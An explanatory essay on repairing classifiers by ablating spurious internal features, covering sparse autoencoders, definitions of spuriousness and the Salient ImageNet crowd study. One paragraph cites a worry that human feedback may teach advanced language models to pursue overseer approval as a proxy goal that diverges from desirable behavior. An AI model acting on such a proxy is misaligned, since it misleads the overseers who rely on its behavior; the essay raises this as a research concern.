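# Who decides which internal feature of a model counts as spurious

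## Where does a judgement enter when a model is repaired feature by feature?

Feature-level repair corrects a neural network after training. Researchers look inside the network for the properties of the input that affect its answers, then switch off the ones that are irrelevant to the task. Deciding which ones are irrelevant requires a judgement about what the task is. The judge is the person, group of people, other model or statistical rule that supplies this judgement.

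A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until the last layer produces an answer. An internal feature is a neuron (one entry in such a list) or a direction (a fixed combination of entries) that responds to a recognisable property of the input. For example, a language model given the word "dog" may encode "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" in its activations (*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, 2024). *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that researchers use "feature" for neurons, directions and components of larger circuits, among other things, and attributes this variation to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

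Training adjusts a network until its answers match the labels, without specifying which properties it should use, so any property that goes along with a label will help. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, describe a classifier for cows and camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stood on green pasture, so the classifier associated pasture with cows and failed on cows standing on a beach. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Pasture and fingers are spurious features, meaning that they go with the label in the data without belonging to the task. A core feature, such as the shape of the cow, is part of what the label means.

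### A classifier for customer emails

Suppose a shop trains a classifier on 1,000 old emails to sort incoming ones into complaints and enquiries. The 500 complaints all came from phones, which add the line "Sent from my phone", while the 500 enquiries all came through a form on the shop's website, which adds nothing. The classifier makes no mistakes on these 1,000 emails, but nobody knows yet whether it responds to the grievance, the signature line or both.

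Inspecting the neurons in the shop's classifier one at a time will probably not help. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that a network represents many more properties than it has neurons by spreading each property across several neurons. One neuron in the classifier might respond to the signature, to the word "Tuesday" and to prices above £50.

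A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a common tool for pulling such mixtures apart. It is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, slightly shortened:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the network. Each v is a fixed direction, the f in front of it is the strength of that feature on this input, b is a constant, and ε is the part of x that the sum doesn't reproduce. Training penalises the SAE for poor reconstruction and for the total of the strengths. The second penalty pushes most of the strengths to zero, so only a small part of the dictionary is active on any one email. The dictionaries used by Marks and colleagues have 64 times as many features as x has entries.

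Switching from neurons to SAE features makes a large difference to anyone who has to interpret them. The same researchers asked raters to score how interpretable individual units were, from 0 to 100. Among the units that most affected a profession classifier, neurons averaged 36.0 and SAE features 81.5. The raters came from a Slack channel for machine learning researchers, so a less specialised group might well have scored the units differently.

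To ablate a feature, the engineer sets its strength to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and runs the rest of the network on the result. If the signature feature has strength 3 on some email, zero ablation subtracts 3v from x. This removes the feature from the rest of the computation, though traces of the signature may remain in other features or in ε.

### The procedure in six steps

Published methods differ in their details, but most follow roughly this order.

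1. Extract the features. The shop's engineer trains an SAE on the classifier's activations and obtains several thousand of them.
2. Rank them by their effect on the output, and keep those above some cut.
3. Describe each one that is left: what it responds to, and what it causes.
4. Give a verdict on each: should the classifier rely on this or not?
5. Edit the model by ablating the features that failed.
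6. Test the edited model, preferably on emails where signature and grievance come apart.

The second step needs a measure. Marks and colleagues use the indirect effect, which is the change in some score m when one feature goes to zero:

IE = m(feature at zero) − m(unchanged)

For a classifier, m can be the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, so m rises as the classifier gets worse. Running the network once for each of thousands of features would take too long, so the effects are estimated from the slope of m instead. Suppose the shop's classifier gives one complaint email a 0.95 probability of being a complaint. The table shows how ablating each of four features would change the result for that email.

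| Description | Probability of "complaint" after ablation | Indirect effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sent from my phone" | 0.60 | 0.46 | spurious |
| Words of grievance ("broken", "refund") | 0.80 | 0.17 | core |
| Exclamation marks | 0.85 | 0.11 | open to dispute |
| Greeting by first name | 0.93 | 0.02 | none: below a cut of 0.1 |

The last two steps can be quite mechanical. In a benchmark that *Aligned Training* (2026) uses, a classifier learns to predict profession from data in which profession and gender are correlated. The testers then set the features that encode gender to zero and measure accuracy on a balanced held-out set. Testers can also ablate the same number of features at random, because removing any features might change the score. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) reports that check on photographs of birds against backgrounds that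 do not match their habitats. Removing the directions related to background from an image model raised accuracy in the worst-scoring group of images from 47.9% to 70.6%, while random removal lowered it to 45.1%. The improvement therefore depended on which directions were removed, and that choice came from a judgement about backgrounds.

### Description and verdict

Describing a feature (step 3) is easy to confuse with judging it (step 4). Marks and colleagues describe one feature in their profession classifier as responding to female-related words in biographies of women and promoting words such as "husband" and "née". They then judged that this feature probably made the classifier favour gender over profession, and ablated it. They kept another feature, which responds to "RN" and "nurse", because they judged that it probably related to the profession.

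A description is a claim about the network, and further observation can refute it. If the engineer writes "phone signature" and the feature turns out to be just as active on "Kind regards", the description was wrong, whatever the shop wants from its software. A verdict also depends on the task. If the shop now uses the same network to find customers who write from phones, because it plans to offer them an app, the signature becomes the right evidence, and the verdict changes even though the feature and its description stay the same.

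The exclamation mark feature is harder to judge. The shop's two managers look at the examples and agree at once on what it responds to. One wants to keep it, because angry customers write that way and tone is part of complaining. The other points out that a calm complaint deserves the same treatment as a furious one, and that cheerful people asking about opening hours use exclamation marks too. Studying the network further wouldn't settle this, because they disagree about what the shop means by "complaint".

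According to Sharkey and colleagues, reverse engineering a network usually takes three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what the parts do, and checking the descriptions. None of these steps determines whether the network should use a part. Anyone who uses these techniques to repair a model has to make that judgement on some other basis.

### Choices before and after the verdict

A judge sees only the features that somebody has already selected. The shop's judge sees three of the four features in the table with a cut of 0.1, but only the signature with a cut of 0.2, so the exclamation marks stay in the model without being discussed. Singla and Feizi worked with neural features, which are single neurons in the last layer before the output of an image model trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to its input. Their model had 2,048 of these, and crowd workers saw five for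 each class of image. More of the spurious ones ranked fourth and fifth than higher up, so Singla and Feizi suggested that a thorough analysis might need to include more than five. An SAE also leaves part of the model's activations unexplained. In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, this leftover term ε accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and no judge can sensibly assess it because nobody can describe it.

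The evidence shown to the judge also varies. The crowd workers saw five photographs with the relevant region highlighted, versions of the photographs that exaggerated the feature, and a panel explaining the class. Marks and colleagues looked at passages of text on which a feature was most active and at the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. *Less is Enough* (2026), a study of how to generate training data, interprets each feature from ten text spans of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). Gentile and colleagues use no example inputs and instead have a language model rate lists of concepts that they computed from the image model's weights. These differences affect how the feature is described, and therefore the verdict. The shop's judge could learn from ten emails ending in "Sent from my phone" what the feature responds to, but not whether it pushes the answer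 towards "complaint".

The wording of the question also affects which attributes are judged spurious. In an early version of their study, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the object's label. Workers marked limbs as spurious for the class "dog", since a dog is still recognisable when its limbs are out of sight. The researchers switched to asking whether the attribute was part of the object, and under that definition limbs count as core. The first wording would cause a similar mistake at the shop. An angry email is still a complaint without the word "refund", so "refund" would be judged spurious and removed.

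The answers about each feature then have to be turned into a decision. In the ImageNet study (ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs), five workers judged each feature. Answers that it showed the background and answers that it showed a separate object both counted as votes for "spurious", and the majority won. A three-to-two split therefore had the same effect as a unanimous vote. In *Less is Enough*, a language model chooses among "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" and "No", and only features rated below "Maybe" count as irrelevant to the task. A repair that used this scale could also delete every feature rated "Maybe". Where to draw the line depends on whether it is worse to lose a core feature or to leave a spurious one in place, which can't be determined from the scale.

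Even the final test involves a decision. Each balanced biography that Marks and colleagues use is labelled for both profession and gender, and someone had to choose profession as the label to score.

### When the labels cannot decide

Labels can sometimes help show which feature is spurious, but they cannot do so for the shop's 1,000 emails. Let g = 1 if an email contains a grievance and 0 otherwise, and let s = 1 if it carries the phone signature and 0 otherwise. Every complaint in the training set has g = 1 and s = 1, and every enquiry has g = 0 and s = 0. A rule could class an email as a complaint if g = 1, if s = 1, if both are 1, or if at least one is. All four rules classify all 1,000 emails correctly. They give different results only when g and s differ, which never happens in the shop's emails, so even a million more emails of the same kind would not show which rule is better.

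Data like these are ambiguous because the intended cue and the unintended cue always agree. Marks and colleagues deliberately built such a set from biographies of male professors and female nurses to test their repair method, SHIFT. Before any repair, the resulting classifier's answers on balanced biographies matched gender 87.4% of the time and profession only 61.9%. The ranking in step 2 doesn't resolve the ambiguity. The signature's indirect effect of 0.46 shows that the shop's classifier relies on it heavily, but the classifier would rely just as heavily on an intended cue.

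Data on which the two cues disagree would break the tie. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, looks at examples where a cue is present but the correct label is not the one the cue suggests. It compares how often the classifier predicts the cue's label on these examples with how often it does so when the cue is absent. For the shop, this means counting how many enquiries sent from phones the classifier labels as complaints. The training set contains no enquiries sent from phones, so there is nothing to count.

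It is not always possible to collect examples that separate the intended feature from the spurious one. Marks and colleagues point to tasks where the examples of each class come from a different source, and to a more troubling case involving goals. A proxy goal is one that a system pursues because it matched the intended goal in training, but that can diverge from it later. For example, a pupil who works to please her teacher may get the same marks all year as one who wants to learn, and the difference appears when she has a teacher who is easily flattered. Marks and colleagues cite other researchers' worry that human feedback may train advanced language models in the same way, on tasks where "overseer approval" and "desirable behavior" predict the reward equally well. The labels would then not distinguish between the two, and if the overseer also judges which of the model's features are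 spurious, critics could call the procedure circular.

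## What makes a feature spurious?

Anyone can check whether a feature correlates with the label by counting how often the two occur together in the data. It is harder to settle whether the feature belongs to the task, because researchers define "belonging" in several ways, and a feature can meet one definition but not another.

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, read 287 papers and recorded the problem each one described with spurious correlations. In 126 papers (44%), the problem was that the correlation does not hold on new data. In 104 it was that the feature is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it is harmful, and in 53 that it is unlike anything a person would use. Some papers gave more than one reason. Only 12 relied on causation, which is what "spurious" refers to in statistics. There is clearly no standard definition, although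 the reasons researchers wrote down may not be the ones that guided their work.

### Correlation without causation

In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious when neither causes the other. It may be a coincidence, or some third thing may cause both. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, starts from this meaning, but its formal definition describes a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label. In the training data, the attribute predicts the label well enough for a model to pick it up, so "non-predictive" has to refer to something beyond that data.

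A correlation without causation can also be useful for prediction. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and bright nights, which both follow the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, so the correlation is spurious, but someone could still predict tides fairly well from the brightness of the night.

The causal meaning is also hard to apply. Testing whether one thing causes another usually means changing the first and watching the second, but a training set is a fixed record. The shop with the email classifier, for example, cannot have last year's angry customers write from their laptops instead.

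### Part of the object, for one class at a time

Singla and Feizi call an attribute spurious for an object if it is likely to appear alongside the object but is not always part of the object's definition. Flowers are spurious for insects because they often appear in photographs of insects but are not part of any insect. This definition does not refer to causes, and people can apply it just by looking at pictures, which matters a good deal if the judges are crowd workers.

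Under this definition, the same feature can be spurious for one class and core for another. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) describes a neuron that probably responds to mountains. Crowd workers voted it spurious for the classes Alpine ibex, ski and marmot, and core for mountain, valley and volcano. These votes are consistent because a volcano is a mountain, while mountains are only where marmots live. Calling the neuron spurious therefore requires naming the class.

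An engineer who repairs the model by setting the mountain neuron to zero for every image stops it from recognising ibexes by their scenery, but also removes evidence it needs to recognise volcanoes. If the neuron is in the last layer, the engineer can instead cut its connection to ibex and keep its connection to volcano, because each neuron there has a separate weight for each class. Features in earlier layers don't have separate weights for each class, so their effects on ibex and volcano are much harder to separate.

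Whether a feature is spurious also depends on which classes exist. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of a man posing with his catch, labelled "tench", a kind of fish. ImageNet has classes for "sturgeon" and "scuba diver" but none for "angler" or "person", so everything in the picture except the fish is spurious. If ImageNet had an "angler" class, the man's hands would be a core feature for that class.

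### The matchstick and its flame

Under Singla and Feizi's definition, a flame is a spurious feature for identifying a matchstick because it is not part of the matchstick. But Singla and colleagues show a photograph that their model classified correctly because of the flame, even though most of the matchstick was outside the frame.

Some invented numbers make it clearer when this works. Take 1,000 images, of which 500 show matches. There are flames in 400 of the match images (80%) and in 50 of the others (10%). Someone who sees a flame, and nothing else, can work out:

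P(match | flame) = 400 / (400 + 50) ≈ 0.89

Before seeing the flame, the probability was 0.5. A rule that answers "match" exactly when there is a flame gets 850 of the 1,000 images right.

Now swap some of the other images for candles, gas hobs and birthday cakes, until 80% of them contain flames too:

P(match | flame) = 400 / (400 + 400) = 0.5

The flame now carries no information about matches, and the same rule gets 500 images right, no better than chance. A model trained on the first set would still treat flames as strong evidence of a match and would call most of the candles matchsticks. The matches are the same in both sets, which differ only in how often other things are on fire.

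Is the flame spurious, then? In the statistical sense it isn't, since striking matches produces flames. Singla and Feizi also give a formal definition, which they take from Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. Write L for the label, C for the core features and S for the spurious one. Then S is spurious if

P(L | C, S) = P(L | C)

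In words, once you know the core features, the spurious feature adds no information about the label. Singla and Feizi call this definition incomplete, because real data may contain other confounding factors. Another problem is that the result depends on what counts as knowing the core features. The flame adds nothing if C is the actual matchstick, present or absent, but it can add a lot if C is whatever shows in the photograph. Suppose that glare hides the stick in 50 of the first set's burning matches, and that every other match is in plain view. Then 550 images have no visible stick, and 50 of them are matches, a probability of 0.09. Of these 550 images, 100 contain a flame, and half of those are matches. When no stick is visible, the flame therefore raises the probability of a match from 0.09 to 0.5, and the equation fails.

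The equation also doesn't determine which feature is the core one. In the shop's 1,000 emails, grievance and phone signature always occur together, so once you know about either one, the other adds nothing, and the equation holds equally well with the two swapped. Somebody has to decide which of them is C before using the equation.

A third approach looks for features whose connection to the label stays the same across environments, and counts a correlation as spurious if it changes between them. An environment is any setting that data might come from, such as one hospital or one country. The best-known version is invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. As Singla and colleagues summarise it, the method assumes that there are features for which the same classifier is best in every environment.

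The two sets of match images could be treated as two environments. The flame gives 0.89 in one and 0.5 in the other, so it is unstable and counts as spurious. If both sets had come from the same photographer and had equally few candles, the flame would have passed. The result therefore depends on which environments somebody thought to include, and Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely say which ones they have in mind. Requiring stability in every environment doesn't help, since every correlation breaks down in some conceivable one. Even "a different place" is vague, because a feature may be stable across cities but not across continents.

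Singla and colleagues cite a more technical objection from Rosenfeld and colleagues, that invariant risk minimisation can fail badly unless the new environment is similar enough to the old ones. If it is similar enough, ordinary training should do just as well. The shop's problem is simpler, since it has only one environment and so has nothing to compare.

### Necessary, sufficient or neither

The "part of the object" criterion is not much use for language, where there may be no object. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) instead ask how editing the text would affect the label. They define two probabilities for a feature x and a label y.

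- **Probability of necessity (PN).** Take a text that has both the feature and the label, and replace the feature with something else that fits. PN is the probability that the label changes.
- **Probability of sufficiency (PS).** Take a text that has neither, and put the feature in. PS is the probability that the text now gets the label y.

Both are averages over the texts in which the feature might appear. The spuriousness of a feature is then 1 − PS.

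The film title "Titanic" scores zero on both PN and PS for the sentiment of a review, because swapping it for another title or adding it to a review doesn't change the sentiment. The word "not" can affect the answer in natural language inference, where a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In one of Joshi and colleagues' examples, the first sentence says that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, and the second says that it will not grow. Without "not" there is no contradiction, so PN is high. But plenty of sentences contain "not" without contradicting anything, so PS is low.

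Both features are spurious by this definition, but a model should ignore "Titanic" and has to use "not", though never on its own. People often describe spurious features as neither necessary nor sufficient, which fits "Titanic" but excludes "not", which is necessary. The difference matters when deleting features. Joshi and colleagues report that removing necessary features from a model's internal representation significantly hurts its performance.

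Some researchers go further and hold that every simple correlation between a single input feature and a label is spurious in a language task, because a dataset that anyone could label from single words would be too easy. Eisenstein's *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) discusses this view, under which the word "brilliant" would be a spurious feature of positive reviews. Joshi and colleagues come close to the same view. Taken strictly, their definition counts a feature as non-spurious only if it is sufficient in every context, and they admit that arguably no feature in language is. In practice, they advise accepting features with a high probability of sufficiency (PS), so someone has to choose the threshold.

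The definition gives odd results for pictures. A volcano needs a mountain, but most mountains are not volcanoes, so the mountain has a high PN and a low PS. It therefore counts as spurious for "volcano", although the crowd voted it core. A match is still a match after its flame is blown out, and a teapot with a flame next to it is still a teapot, so the flame's PN and PS for "match" are both zero. This puts the flame in the same group as "Titanic", even though it raised the probability of a match from 0.5 to 0.89 in the first set of images. PN and PS measure how an edit changes the correct label, not how much someone can infer from the feature.

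To calculate either probability, someone has to say how the edited text should be labeled. Joshi and colleagues suggest having a language model fill in the replacement words and then collecting new labels, and add that domain knowledge is often enough. But if the shop's two managers labeled a furious email with its exclamation marks removed, they might well disagree again.

It is also hard to test whether a model relies too heavily on a necessary feature. Language inference models tend to assume that one sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. Joshi and colleagues tested a model called RoBERTa-large on pairs of sentences that share most of their words but where the second does not follow from the first. It got 56.2% right on a purpose-built test set and 93.6% on similar pairs from the dataset it had trained on. But the purpose-built pairs also contain constructions that are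 rare in the training data, such as passives, so the low score may partly reflect trouble with grammar. The same caution applies to any data on which two cues disagree, because something else has usually changed too.

### Intention, human habits and harm

Marks and colleagues judge a feature more directly, by whether the person who set the task intended the model to use it. This standard is how they could call gender spurious in a profession classifier. Many rules can fit the same training set, as with the shop's emails, and Bell and Wang add that the developer can't fully write down the rule they want, since a developer who could wouldn't need to train a model.

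But an intention can be as vague as the data. The shop's two managers agreed about what a complaint was until somebody asked them about exclamation marks. Neither had an intention about exclamation marks before that, so the verdict would partly create the standard it was supposed to apply.

Some repair methods take the intention as an input. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs of skin tumours in which coloured bandages appear next to half of the benign tumours and only 0.5% of the malignant ones. Somebody marks which photographs contain a bandage, and the method finds the SAE features that correlate most with those marks and sets them to zero. With 25 marked photographs from each of four groups, accuracy on the hardest group, malignant tumours with bandages, rose from 33.5% to 74.9% in one of the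 two networks tested. The method doesn't check whether bandages are the right thing to remove. If somebody had instead marked tumours with irregular borders, which doctors treat as a warning sign, it would have set the features that correlate most with those marks to zero.

Ahsan and colleagues describe spurious features as ones that "coincidentally correlate" with the label, but their opening example doesn't quite fit. A model for finding fractures in CT scans relied on the safety blankets that the hospital gave to inpatients. People with broken bones are presumably more likely to be inpatients, so the blanket, rather like the flame, is some evidence of a fracture without being part of one.

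Another standard is whether a person would use the feature. Some researchers fault image models for relying on texture where people rely on shape. Bell and Wang, who quote them, object that some findings about human vision vary between societies, so it isn't obvious which humans to copy. They add that people often want a machine that does better than humans, such as one that spots a disease doctors miss.

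Harm is a separate criterion, because a correlation can be real and stable but still unacceptable. Bell and Wang point out that a lot of online abuse is aimed at minorities, so a mention of a minority group does predict that a comment is toxic. A filter that uses this correlation will also remove harmless comments by and about those people. Researchers also apply the word "spurious" where harm is unlikely. In a popular dataset of celebrity photographs, 95% of the blond people are women, and researchers call it spurious when a model uses gender to guess hair colour, although this is unlikely to hurt anyone much.

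The table applies most of these standards to three features.

| A feature is spurious if… | Flame, for "matchstick" | Mountain, for "volcano" | "Not", for "contradiction" |
|---|---|---|---|
| it is not part of the object | spurious | core | there is no object |
| it adds nothing once the core features are known | depends on whether the stick is visible | core, if somebody has listed it as core | core, if somebody has listed it as core |
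| its link to the label is unstable | depends on the environments | depends on the environments | depends on the environments |
| it has a low probability of sufficiency | spurious (irrelevant) | spurious (necessary) | spurious (necessary) |
| the task-setter did not intend it | depends on the task-setter | presumably core | presumably core |
| a person would not use it | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |

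### What removing a spurious feature can cost

Calling a feature spurious seems to imply that the model would be better off without it. Singla and colleagues checked this for an ImageNet model by comparing the images it correctly and incorrectly assigned to each class. In 84 classes, the incorrectly assigned images had stronger spurious features and weaker core features than the correctly assigned ones, which suggests that the spurious features were causing mistakes. The model classified one fireboat as an airship, apparently because of a cloudy sky. In 17 classes, presumably including some like the matchstick, the pattern was reversed and the spurious features were helping. Singla and colleagues warn that removing spurious features completely may have unintended consequences.

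Khani and Liang prove something stronger. Even a feature that adds no information at all can be worth keeping. Their simplest example has two core features, z₁ and z₂, a target y and a spurious feature s:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂

s = z₁ + αz₂

Here α is a fixed number. Since s is calculated from the core features, it adds no information once you know them, so it is spurious in the sense of the equation for L, C and S. The single training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Of the models that fit this example, training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

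Without s, the model puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂, because it has seen nothing that would tell it about z₂. With s, it can put a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which gives a smaller sum of squares (2 instead of 4). Written out in terms of the core features, this second model predicts

z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂

If α = 2, that is exactly right, and removing s makes the model wrong on every example where z₂ isn't zero. If α = −2, removing s improves the model. Removing s makes the model worse whenever α is between 0 and 4. Relying on the spurious feature amounts to guessing about something the training data left out, and the guess may be good or bad.

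Khani and Liang show that the relation between a spurious feature and the label is not enough to tell whether removing the feature will increase or reduce a model's error. Removal can increase the error even on balanced data, where each label occurs equally often with each value of the feature.

They also experimented with neural networks. One learned to tell whether celebrities in photographs were wearing lipstick, and the spurious feature was whether they were wearing earrings.

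| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

The overall loss is one percentage point, but one group gains nearly 26 points and another loses nearly 11.

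In a second experiment, they removed identity words, such as "gay" and "black", from a classifier of toxic comments. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. Among comments containing the word "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless ones and fell by 40 points on toxic ones, so the classifier would flag fewer harmless comments but miss far more abuse. Part of the 40-point fall comes from the labels, since the raters had marked some comments as toxic for little more than calling a user gay. But some comments that are toxic about one group would not be toxic about another, so the identity word is sometimes necessary in Joshi and colleagues' sense.

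Removing one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour from the lipstick model but left earrings in, accuracy for people wearing only earrings dropped from 37.0% to 33.3%.

I would not expect these exact effects in a large model, and neither the proof nor the experiments show them there. The proof covers linear models with more features than training examples, the lipstick network had only 1,000 labelled photographs, and the gap shrank with more data in the experiment that varied the amount. Khani and Liang also trained a new model without the feature each time, whereas feature-level repair ablates the feature in a finished network without further training.

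The loss of accuracy can sometimes be avoided as well. Khani and Liang used the model that had access to earrings to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a second model on them that could not use earrings. The second model reached 83.2% accuracy overall and kept nearly all of the improvement for the earrings-only group. Singla and colleagues trained a model on images with noise added outside the core regions and penalized it for being sensitive to the noisy areas. Its accuracy on images with noisy surroundings rose from 52.0% to 63.9%, and its ordinary accuracy did not fall. Both results suggest that retraining a model to rely less on a feature is safer than deleting the feature.

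### Whose intention counts?

If a feature is spurious because someone did not intend it, it matters who that person is. A well-known case from medicine shows how people could reasonably disagree. In 2018, Zech and colleagues studied models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Bell and Wang recount that the model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears in the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals put it in slightly different places, so the model could use the token to identify the hospital and predict how common the disease was there. Singla and colleagues add that the model did poorly on X-rays from hospitals it had not seen.

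Bell and Wang list four possible complaints about this model: the token is irrelevant, relying on it won't work elsewhere, no doctor would diagnose anyone that way, and patients could come to harm. All four count against the token, but an invented example makes the case less clear. Suppose 30% of the patients X-rayed at hospital A have pneumonia and 5% of those at hospital B, and a certain shadow is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. A patient with that shadow then has a 63% chance of pneumonia at hospital A and a 17% chance at hospital B.

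A developer who wants the best average accuracy at these hospitals has good reason to keep the token, because those two percentages are correct. A radiologist may want it removed because she already allows for which hospital she works in, and if the score does too, she will count the same fact twice. A patient with pneumonia at hospital B is worse off with the token, because it lowers her score for a reason unrelated to her lungs. These positions are a reconstruction, since Bell and Wang's account documents the token but not any dispute about it.

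In practice, the developer usually decides which features count as spurious, because the developer picks the labels, the test data and often the judge. That control is a poor reason to prefer the developer's intention. The radiologist has a better claim to decide how the score should work, because she has to combine it with everything else she knows, and the patient has the best claim to decide which errors are tolerable.

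Bell and Wang mention a proposal by Lopez-Paz and colleagues that parties with different interests, including developers and intended users, should each define their own tests. Patients don't use an X-ray model, so they would have to be added. The developer might test the model on new scans from the same three hospitals, the radiologist might test it on scans with the corner covered, and a patients' group might count the missed cases at each hospital separately. A model that relies on the token could pass the first test and fail the other two. Somebody would still have to decide whether those failures are enough to keep it out of use.

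## What did crowd workers decide about ImageNet's neural features?

A developer can also leave the judgement to people with no stake in the model. Singla and Feizi did this for part of ImageNet in 2021 through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Singla and colleagues extended the work to all 1,000 classes the following year. About one neural feature in eight was spurious according to the workers' votes. However, the workers were only asked where in a photograph a feature was, not whether a model should rely on it. The researchers had decided in advance which locations counted as spurious.

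### Choosing five neurons per class

The features came from a ResNet-50, a common type of image classifier, trained to resist misleading changes to its input. Neurons in such a "robust" model tend to respond to things that people can recognise. Altering a photograph to excite one of these neurons produces visible objects or textures, whereas in an ordinary model it mostly produces noise. However, robust models are less accurate. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the same robust model scored 57.9% on ImageNet, while good ordinary classifiers scored above 80%.

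Nobody could inspect all 2,048 neurons for every class, so Singla and Feizi ranked them with a simple product:

importance of neuron j for class i = (average activation of j) × (weight from j to i)

The average covers the training images that the model assigns to class i, so the product is the neuron's average contribution to the score for that class. Workers saw the five neurons with the highest importance. An earlier method had ranked neurons by how closely they tracked the model's mistakes. Singla and Feizi dropped that method because a model can use a spurious feature and still be right nearly every time, leaving few mistakes to track.

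Averaging can hide a cue that appears in only some photographs. Suppose one neuron responds to wings and another to bird feeders, and each has a weight of 0.5 for the class "hummingbird". The wing neuron has an activation of 1 on every hummingbird photograph, so its importance is 0.5. The feeder neuron has an activation of 4, but only on the 15% of photographs that show a feeder, so its average activation is 0.6 and its importance is 0.3. On those photographs, the feeder adds 2 to the score, four times as much as the wings. But if there were five neurons like the wing neuron, the workers would not be shown the feeder neuron.

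The first study covered 232 ImageNet classes, mostly those on which an ordinary or a robust ResNet-50 did particularly well or badly. These classes were not a random sample, but the share of spurious features was similar in the remaining 768.

### What the workers had to answer

Each task paired one neuron with one class. Workers could read a definition of the class and its broader category, follow links to Wikipedia and look at three sample photographs. Heatmaps marked the relevant region in red on the five photographs that activated the neuron most. Workers also had amplified versions of these five photographs for cases where the red region covered two things. In a photograph of a cougar behind wires, for example, the heatmap covered both, but the amplified version showed that the neuron responded to the wires.

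Workers then chose one of three descriptions of the red region. The form gave examples of each.

| Answer | Some of the examples on the form | Counts as a vote for |
|---|---|---|
| Background of the main object | greenery behind a grasshopper, water behind an albatross, a flower behind a bee | spurious |
| Some other object | a baby in a bassinet, graffiti on a freight car, flowers with a groom | spurious |
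| Part of the main object | a cat's whiskers, a lobster's legs, the structure of a steel bridge | core |

The third column was not on the form. It is the rule that Singla and Feizi applied afterwards.

The wording came out of the pilot in which workers had called a dog's limbs spurious. Those workers had applied the first definition correctly, but the researchers already thought limbs should be core, so they changed the definition to match. That is a sensible way to improve a questionnaire, but it means the later votes aren't evidence for the definition.

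In some cases, workers could find the answer in the examples on the form. Albatross was one of the 232 classes, and workers voted one of its background features spurious. If that feature was water, as seems likely, the answer was already there. A worker who thought flowers were a reasonable clue to a bee could say so only in the comments box.

Workers had to give a reason for each answer and rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and the researchers rejected short or generic reasons. Only people with at least 1,000 earlier tasks and a 95% approval rate could take part. They received $0.10 per task and earned about $8 an hour on average, so each task took about 45 seconds. That is probably enough time to see where a red patch falls, but not to think hard about what a label should mean.

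The written reasons also show that the workers' votes depended mostly on the heatmaps. The word "highlighted", which referred to the heatmaps, appears in them more than 1,200 times, and "amplified" only 29 times. This is partly because workers were told to ignore the amplified images unless the red region covered several objects.

Singla and Feizi warn that the method may miss cues with no particular location, such as gender or race. A heatmap can mark a face but can't show which property of the face matters. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, partly addressed this by also looking at the photographs that activate a neuron least. In a classifier of blond and brown hair in celebrity photographs, some neurons responded to faces instead of hair, and the people in the most and least activating photographs appeared to differ by race. The researchers concluded that a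 model might associate brown skin with brown hair, which they believed nobody had reported for this dataset. The ImageNet workers saw only the most activating photographs when they judged each neuron, so they could not have made this comparison.

### What they decided

| | First study (2021) | All of ImageNet (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 232 | 1,000 |
| Pairs of class and neuron | 1,160 | 5,000 |
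| Pairs voted spurious | 160 (13.8%) | 630 (12.6%) |
| Classes with at least one spurious feature | 93 | 357 |
| Classes with all five features spurious | 3 | 15 |

The figures in the right-hand column include those from the first study. The 2022 round added 468 spurious pairs, which should bring the total to 628, so two of the reported 630 are unaccounted for.

In the first study, space bar, miniskirt and seat belt were the only classes for which workers judged every feature spurious. A photograph of a space bar presumably also shows the rest of the keyboard, and a photograph of a miniskirt usually shows legs. Under the workers' instructions, the other keys and the legs count as separate objects. The verdicts are reasonable, but an engineer who acted on all of them would delete the five neurons most important for recognising a space bar, which might leave the model with little basis for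 recognising one.

Deleting a neuron could also hurt performance on other classes. Wang and colleagues found that 63.8% of the features that were spurious for one class were core for another, as with the mountain neuron. The workers' votes therefore do not support removing most of these neurons from the whole model.

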